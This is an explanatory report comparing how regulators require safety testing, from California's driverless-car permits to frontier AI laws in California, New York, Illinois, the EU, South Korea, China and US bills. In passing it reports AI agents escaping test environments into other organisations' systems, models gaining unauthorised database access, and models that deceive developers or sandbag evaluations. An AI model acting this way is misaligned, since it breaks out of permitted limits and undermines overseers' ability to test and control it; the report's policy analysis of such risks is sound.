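Much of the drop in 2024 was probably due to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which lost its driverless permits in October 2023. These totals understate the testing because they leave out private tracks, other states and simulation, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They also exclude commercial driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than twice the test miles of all the companies in the table combined. Most of the evidence about how driverless cars behave on California's roads therefore dates from after the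 state let them carry customers.

The safety evidence for driverless cars is mostly good. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would be over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The figure for all injuries also adjusts for human crashes that aren't reported to the police.

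Waymo did this analysis itself, but outside researchers have reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, police-reportable crashes fell by only 35%, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes another limit of the study, which is that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. The institute could assess only Waymo because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage.

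Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has had problems. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noting that earlier restrictions and repairs, after similar incidents in May, had not solved the problem (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo says there was no collision or injury on Highway 101. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

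An excellent record on city streets is weak evidence about roadworks on a freeway, where speeds are higher and the layout may have changed overnight. Waymo had passed every stage of the permit process and still had this fault. But the process let the state stop the dangerous use without stopping the rest. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, and it can resume driverless freeway driving when it satisfies the DMV that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. That gives the company a strong reason to do more testing on what went wrong.

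The DMV could not have been so precise a year earlier. Its only formal penalty under the 2018 rules was to suspend or revoke a permit, and it had done that to just two companies. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet after negotiating with the DMV. In October, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The DMV then revoked the permit, after claims that Cruise had stopped a video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Other companies almost certainly noticed, but the episode also revealed how much the DMV relied on what companies chose to show it.

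Until this year, companies with deployment permits also did not have to tell the DMV when their cars got stuck in traffic, so the department learned of these failures from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The new rules require companies to report such stoppages and their total mileage.

### Why driving produced more testing than hiring

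The three regimes differ in almost every respect, which makes it hard to isolate a cause, so the best comparison is within driving, between California's rule and the federal one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has encouraged self-driving car makers to submit safety assessments for nearly a decade, but nobody needs one to get a permit. Covington says that companies have mostly sent in general descriptions of their products. California asks for evidence in 14 areas and can refuse the permit. The task and the danger are the same, which suggests that the power to refuse has a large effect on the evidence a regulator gets. It is less certain that this power has as large an effect on testing. Companies drove millions of test miles a year before California set any minimum, and they would probably have driven some of those miles even if California couldn't refuse permits, because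 a robotaxi company that skipped testing would soon have crashes and lose its passengers.

A regulator's power to refuse a product gets companies to test it, but how thoroughly they test depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. Many medical devices have little public evidence behind them, even though the FDA can refuse them. A maker using the 510(k) route only has to show that its device matches an earlier one, and few companies will pay for a large clinical trial that the law doesn't require.

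Whether outsiders can see a harm seems to matter more than whether it can be measured. Anyone with the data can calculate New York's bias ratio in an afternoon, which is much easier than showing that a car is safe, yet few employers have published one. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, whereas if a robotaxi drives into a construction site, the workers see it happen and somebody may well film it. Visibility also makes the regulator's job easier, because the public finds many of the failures.

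The wording that determines when a rule applies matters at least as much, and it may be the simplest explanation for New York's numbers. An employer can very plausibly argue that its software did not "substantially assist" a decision, and New York lets it decide that question in private, whereas a company cannot plausibly argue that a car with an empty driver's seat has a driver. The effect of expertise is harder to judge separately. The DMV and the FDA both have people who review applications in their field, while New York gave its law to a department that handles general consumer and workplace complaints. The gap between one problem and 17 suggests that the department missed things a more careful reviewer could find. But an agency that has to decide on permits also gets information, and a reason to hire experts, that a complaints office does not.

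The narrow task is the condition that general-purpose models are least able to meet. Driving is complex, but everyone can agree on what a crash is, and a company can limit its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather while it gathers evidence. A brain-scan program has an even narrower task. In both cases, the company seeking permission has usually built the whole system, so its engineers can retrain the model if a test reveals a fault. The supplier of the triage assistant doesn't control the model it uses, so however much testing a permit required, it would have to ask the developer to fix any faults it found in the model.

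## How rules for general-purpose models require testing

A model-based rule puts the duty to test on the developer, which can retrain the model, limit who gets it or keep it off the market. If a developer does not know whether its newly trained frontier model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, California requires it to publish how it investigates such risks, while Europe requires it to investigate them. Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government stop the release if the model could do this. The table lists the rules roughly from lightest to strictest.

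| Rule | Trigger and responsible company | What the tests look for | Who carries them out | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Training compute and revenue; the developer | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own method | The developer | A published summary |
| Illinois's SB 315 (in full from 2028) | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | A published summary and audit results |
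| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute or a listed use; the company behind the system | Risks over the system's life | The company | The ministry can order corrections |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Training compute or designation by the Commission; the developer | Systemic risks, four of them named | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | No release, under the code; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
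| China's generative AI rules | A service open to the public; the provider | Forbidden, discriminatory or unreliable output | The provider or a hired tester, then the authorities | No filing, so no lawful launch |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training compute, revenue and spending; the developer | Catastrophic risks | Licensed private verifiers | The government can block the model in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | An advanced model; the developer | Dangers of advanced models | Private verifiers | No approval, so no release |
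| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A frontier model; the developer | Whether the model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

### Publishing a safety plan in three US states

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that frontier AI rules in different places increasingly rely on published safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they look for and reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such a framework from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

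The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people can get elsewhere in much the same form does not count. To test its model for the virus risk, the developer would therefore have to compare what an amateur could learn from the model with what they could learn from textbooks and search engines, which is harder than asking the model a list of questions.

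SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe ten matters, but it does not require any particular test. The ten include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses that finding when deciding whether to release the model, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. A developer that rarely uses third parties could probably satisfy the last item by saying so.

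The duty to test comes from the developer's own promises. The developer must publish its framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore requires a month of virology tests before every release if the developer has promised them in its framework, but only a short quiz if that is all it has promised. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A competent reader could often spot a weak test from such a summary, although the developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

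Under SB 53, a developer can still release a model that does badly in tests, as long as the developer's framework allows the release and the developer does not mislead anyone about the risk. If the framework forbids the release, the developer must follow it but can also rewrite it. The developer then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also does not create the Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen development under SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

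The published report covers only models the developer makes available to others, but a model can do damage earlier, while the developer's own staff are using it. SB 53 requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In principle, the state could learn from these reports which dangers the tests had missed. But losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Developers would probably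 not have to report such a break-in unless the model had deceived its own developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, or the damage was enormous.

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's general approach, which lets companies design their own precautions while collecting evidence for later laws. They argue that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The approach is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows which tests to require. The guide calls it "trust but verify", but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the state documents to read and a right to sue, but no power to test a model itself.

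The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). The state later amended the act to follow California's model, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits.

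Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must then hire an independent third party every year for what Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a compliance audit. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and the publication of the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

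Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from developers reporting on themselves to independent verification. An audit of compliance checks whether the developer kept its promises. It could show that the developer skipped the virology test, ran it on an earlier version of the model or left an unfavorable result out of the summary. It might not show that the test was too easy, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without judging whether the plan was good. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release, when the developer has already replaced it.

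### Europe's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever they have promised in their own policies. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including red teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. A developer that has done no evaluation is in breach of the Act, but it is unclear whether it would also be in breach of California's law.

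Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how many. A harmonised standard should eventually do that. Until then, a developer can rely on the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

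Under the code, the developer first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: loss of human control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and then write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm. For the virus, a scenario might describe an amateur's steps from choosing a pathogen to growing it, including those at which untrained people usually fail.

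The developer then gathers evidence. Some comes from scientific literature, past incidents and interviews with experts, and the rest comes from evaluations of the model. The developer might start with a set of virology questions and go on to an uplift study, in which one group of novices works with the model and another has only the internet. If the first group gets much further on a harmless stand-in for the real task, the model is giving novices help that the internet alone does not. The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

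The code also requires testers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, because a model may refuse a dangerous question asked plainly but answer it after a clever rewording or a little extra training. Testers must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately performing badly. They need enough computing power, access to the model and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. No law in the three American states contains anything this specific.

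Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable levels of risk in advance, and must leave a safety margin for dangers that its tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, it may not release the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. However, the developer itself defines the levels and judges whether the model has reached them, much as the supplier of the triage assistant chooses its own pass mark.

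As some check on that judgement, the developer must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already proved safe in that respect, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may matter a great deal for biological weapons, because few people are qualified to test for that risk and some of the relevant information is secret.

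Finally, the developer puts all of this in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment, and include any reports from outside evaluators. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the testers asked. The developer must deliver the report by the time it releases the model, but doesn't have to wait for a reply before release. In some cases, it may send a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

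After that, the code calls for lighter evaluations at points the developer sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training, and for regular updates to the report.

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 in its first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, and if those do not settle whether a developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also use either method to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer may have to provide access to the model through its usual interface or by other means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever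 is higher.

These powers go well beyond those of the three American states, but the AI Office can use most of them only after a model's release. California's motor vehicle department, by contrast, can keep a driverless car off the road until it is satisfied. If the virus test was poor, the AI Office might not find out until it received a report on the day the model went on sale. A company can carry out a recall by switching off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone may have a copy.

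### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue this exemption means the law does not cover pre-release testing. The issue became urgent after AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

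The wording gives those lawyers a good case. The exemption explicitly mentions testing, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer that never releases a model, or has not released it yet, can argue that Article 55 does not apply.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk seem to apply before a model is released. Article 55 refers to risks that may come from a model's "development", and the Act's preamble says that developers should evaluate these models, particularly before first putting them on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, which can happen long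 before release.

The exemption probably matters less for the duty to test than for safety during the tests. Once a developer sells a model in Europe, the Commission can ask for evidence of an evaluation and fine the developer if there is none, so the developer cannot use the exemption to avoid testing a product it intends to sell. If a model breaks out of a badly isolated test and is never released, the developer has a much stronger case for the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit may not apply to an unplanned breakout, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. Models that a company keeps for its own use are an even harder case, and they may be its most capable.

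### South Korea's two triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both uses and models. Its use-based part lists "high-impact" areas such as medical devices, hiring and loans. A company that offers AI for one of these areas must have a risk management plan, arrange human oversight and keep records of its safety measures. It only has to try to assess the effect on people's rights beforehand.

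The model-based part applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The company could hardly assess the virus risk without some testing, but the law does not specify a method or require an outside evaluator.

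The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. Disobeying the order carries a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small gives a company that can afford to train a frontier model almost no reason to test, though the law may still lead companies to test if they value a good relationship with the ministry.

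### China's question banks

China requires providers to test some generative AI services before the public can use them. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Most public chatbots fit that description. The measures do not apply to research or to tools that a company uses only internally.

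The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, describes the assessment. It is formally only recommended, but a provider seeking approval has good reason to follow it. The provider prepares three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and checks the model's answers.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
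| Questions that might produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The largest bank must cover 31 kinds of risk. Eight of them concern political and social order, such as undermining national unity or promoting violence, and nine concern discrimination. The others include trade secrets, privacy, and inaccurate answers in services that need to be reliable. The third bank contains ordinary questions about subjects like Chinese history, culture and ethnic groups, which the chatbot must answer, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse anything remotely sensitive.

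The provider must also check the training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The supplier of the triage assistant could not do this check.

A provider may do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It then files the results with the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials test the service with their own questions before accepting the filing. This second test matters because a developer could train its model to pass a question bank it wrote itself. A company that builds an app on a model already on file can usually use a simpler registration, so one test of the model can serve many products.

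This system has features of both kinds of rule. It applies to any service offered to the public, whatever the service's purpose or the model's size. But the test concerns the model's answers, and a hospital's chatbot gets much the same questions as one that writes poems. As a result, China tests many more models than a compute threshold would cover, including small ones, but learns less about how any of them performs at a particular job.

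A pass rate is a sensible measure for many of the harms on the list. If a chatbot gives 100 bad answers out of 1,000, the provider can keep improving it. For the virus, one complete and correct answer might be enough to cause harm, and a model that gave it would still pass if its other answers were good. The technical document that came before the standard called for providers to pay attention to biological and chemical weapons, malicious software and models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no questions or pass rate for them. China's rule is therefore strict about permission but fairly undemanding about the dangers that Europe and California have singled out.

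### Three US proposals for outside testing and approval

Three serious proposals in Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026), would require more than disclosure. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

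The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for much of this in a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026), signed by organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. The letter called for binding safety standards written by the government, and for independent evaluations both before companies use models internally and before they sell them. Disclosure alone would not meet either demand. The letter cited the summer's incidents as its reason.

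Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. That version would require large developers to publish a framework like the one California requires, but an official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it. Each developer would also have to hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed its framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other beyond the audit fee.

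The largest developers would face a more demanding review by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses. It would judge whether the framework, the company's management and its precautions were good enough, a question that an audit of compliance can miss. The verifier would have to show the government in advance which methods and measures it would use. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The verifier would therefore have a strong reason to report problems, even if the developer might prefer a more lenient verifier.

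The July text has an unusual definition of "good enough". A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. Many people would reject that gamble, particularly if the benefits went to the company's customers and the disaster happened to everyone else. The larger problem in practice would be that nobody can estimate a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster with any confidence.

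The July bill also broadened the duty to report incidents. The duty would cover any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt, and models that deceive their developers. An earlier federal draft had also dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out deceptive models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The Commerce Secretary could order a suspension or restriction if a catastrophe seemed imminent, but a developer would not need permission for an ordinary release (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers suggests that even the original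 was too strong for some in the industry. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would have to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would require officials to notice a danger and act in time. Private verifiers would do the testing under the MONITOR Act as well. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

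The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, outlined their plans in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were used internally or released. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for dangers that the official tests leave out.

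The draft differs most from the other rules in the table by requiring testing before internal use. Our developer's staff might have worked with the new model for months before applying to release it, and a model that could evade control or attack other computers would be dangerous throughout that time. The draft also lets the government require a company to limit how fast its models gain capabilities and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

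Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the routine tests would start around July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Until the tests started, the Secretary would lack the evaluations meant to inform decisions about using that power.

The choice of tester also depends on who is available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a system of private assessors would have to be built from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. But the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, officials would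 have to either delay models that might be safe or approve them after a hurried review, and companies would press hard for approval.

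## How the law picks which models or companies must test

Suppose two laws both required a month of virology tests before a model's release, but one applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations and the other to models trained with more than 10^26. Judging by a list from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the first law would have covered at least 33 models in mid-2025 and the second perhaps two, so the first would have produced about sixteen times as much testing. The trigger for testing can also change what developers do, because a company may be able to avoid the requirement by training a smaller model or by not finding out how dangerous its model is.

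### Counting the operations

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training corrects it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

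6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

In Europe, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risks. The developer can use benchmark scores or forecasts to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to make the case and comply in the meantime. It can't argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*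 (Sexton, 2026) points out that the California and New York laws don't explicitly grant this kind of power.

Epoch's list, which ends in mid-2025, mentions 22 models that might be above 10^25, besides the 33. The two above 10^26 were xAI's Grok 3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, but developers often keep these figures secret. The true numbers are almost certainly higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028.

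### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to reserve chips before it starts training, so it knows roughly how much computing it will use. The Commission therefore expects the developer to estimate that amount before the main training run begins. The estimate can give officials months of notice and gives the developer time to prepare its tests. A measure of the model's abilities could not provide this lead time, because the model does not exist yet.

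Training compute was also once a fairly good guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI can estimate an ordinary model's training compute from its benchmark scores alone, and when it checked this method against known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer each question.

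### What training compute misses

*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares compute thresholds in several jurisdictions, found that none of them bases a duty on the computing used to run a model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers, and on many tasks it does better if it has longer to work, which uses more computing. A customer with a large budget can therefore get more out of the same model than a customer with a small one.

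OpenAI trained o1 partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training for this kind of reasoning can take very little compute for the improvement it brings. The EU's count includes that training, but an operation used for it counts the same as one used for predicting text, even if it adds far more ability. GPT-5 shows how large this effect can be. On the earlier trend, it would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it used less than its predecessor.

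Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, weakens the measure further. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that training a small model on a large one's written reasoning takes less compute than using reinforcement learning on the small model, and works notably better. The European Commission counts the operations that generate those answers, unless the answers are public, but not the operations that trained the large model. A developer could use 10^27 operations to train the large model and 10^24 to train the small one, and the small model would be far below either threshold. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that clause.

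The best-known model to fall below the compute threshold is o1-mini, the small version of o1. Epoch thinks it was probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which would put it below even Europe's threshold. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in coding and mathematics.

A more recent case is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that its cyber capabilities roughly matched those of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Epoch roughly estimates that training an older Z.ai model, GLM-4-Plus, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. GLM-5.3 is below the American threshold unless Z.ai used almost three times as many operations to train it.

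Thresholds also count each model separately, although developers increasingly combine models into one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each was cheap to train. If a system runs on a large model, the developer must already test that model, so the gap mainly affects systems built from small models.

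These gaps widen over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold set at the frontier would be about one twenty-fifth of frontier compute two years later. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary models but also exempt more small, capable ones, so no single number fixes both problems. The Commission can adjust its threshold and add benchmarks without a new act of Parliament, whereas California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, according to Maldonado.

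Regulators must also decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan listed several unresolved cases in July 2025, and the Commission settled some of them later that month. It counts the operations used to generate private artificial training data, including examples that the developer threw away. It does not count research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording may soon be outdated, because a model could discover a better design for its successor without a human learning the lesson, a case Ball and Ramakrishnan had also raised. They worry that states will answer such questions differently, so that a developer has duties in one state and none in another.

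Compute is still a useful first filter because small models have mostly gained new abilities at the same time as larger ones or later. Tests of the largest models therefore give some warning of what small models will soon be able to do, but they can't show whether a small model's own safeguards work.

### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

A law could instead apply directly to models that have a dangerous ability. This would create the perverse incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about, because a developer might avoid the law's duties by never running the virus test.

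Suppose the developer thinks that the test has a one in five chance of finding this ability and that the resulting duties would cost $50 million in precautions and delay. Running the test would then cost it $10 million on average, plus the price of the test itself. The developer has other reasons to test, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits, but this law would give it a reason not to. Less testing would also hurt the public, which relies heavily on developers' own tests to learn what frontier models can do.

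US drug regulation avoids this problem by requiring a company to test a new drug and submit the results before selling it, even if nothing suggests the drug is dangerous. A company that would rather not know the results therefore cannot skip the tests and still sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto "approval regulation". They argue that it leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the company would have settled for.

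A duty to test would remove most of a developer's incentive to avoid testing, but the developer would still have an incentive to test less thoroughly. It could ask its model ten easy questions and truthfully report that it found no problems. The duty therefore needs rules about how thorough the tests must be, like those in Europe's code of practice, or testers who are independent of the developer. It also helps if officials know when a test is taking place. Carpenter and Ezell note that in the United States a drug must have an approved status before a company can study it in people, so a trial is hard to hide. An AI developer, however, can run a test on its own computers and keep a bad result secret.

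A law that requires testing also has to use a crude measure, such as compute or company size, to pick who must test, because nobody knows whether a model has a dangerous ability until someone has tested for it. The test results can then determine what the developer must do next. Europe's law works roughly this way in practice. It formally covers models with "high-impact capabilities", but it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have them.

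Developers have less incentive to avoid measuring their models when the law is based on general ability instead of danger. Article 51 applies to models that match the most advanced ones, and most developers measure that anyway because customers want to see the scores. Maldonado wants the US government's testing centre, CAISI, to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. If CAISI also ran the tests, a developer could not avoid the rules by leaving its model untested, although CAISI would need access to the model before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that even then, a dangerous ability may appear during training, when it is hardest to measure.

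### Revenue and cost floors

California combines its compute threshold with the $500 million revenue floor. New York at first required the model's computing to have cost at least $100 million, but the March 2026 amendments replaced that floor with California's language. Maldonado says Illinois has the same definition.

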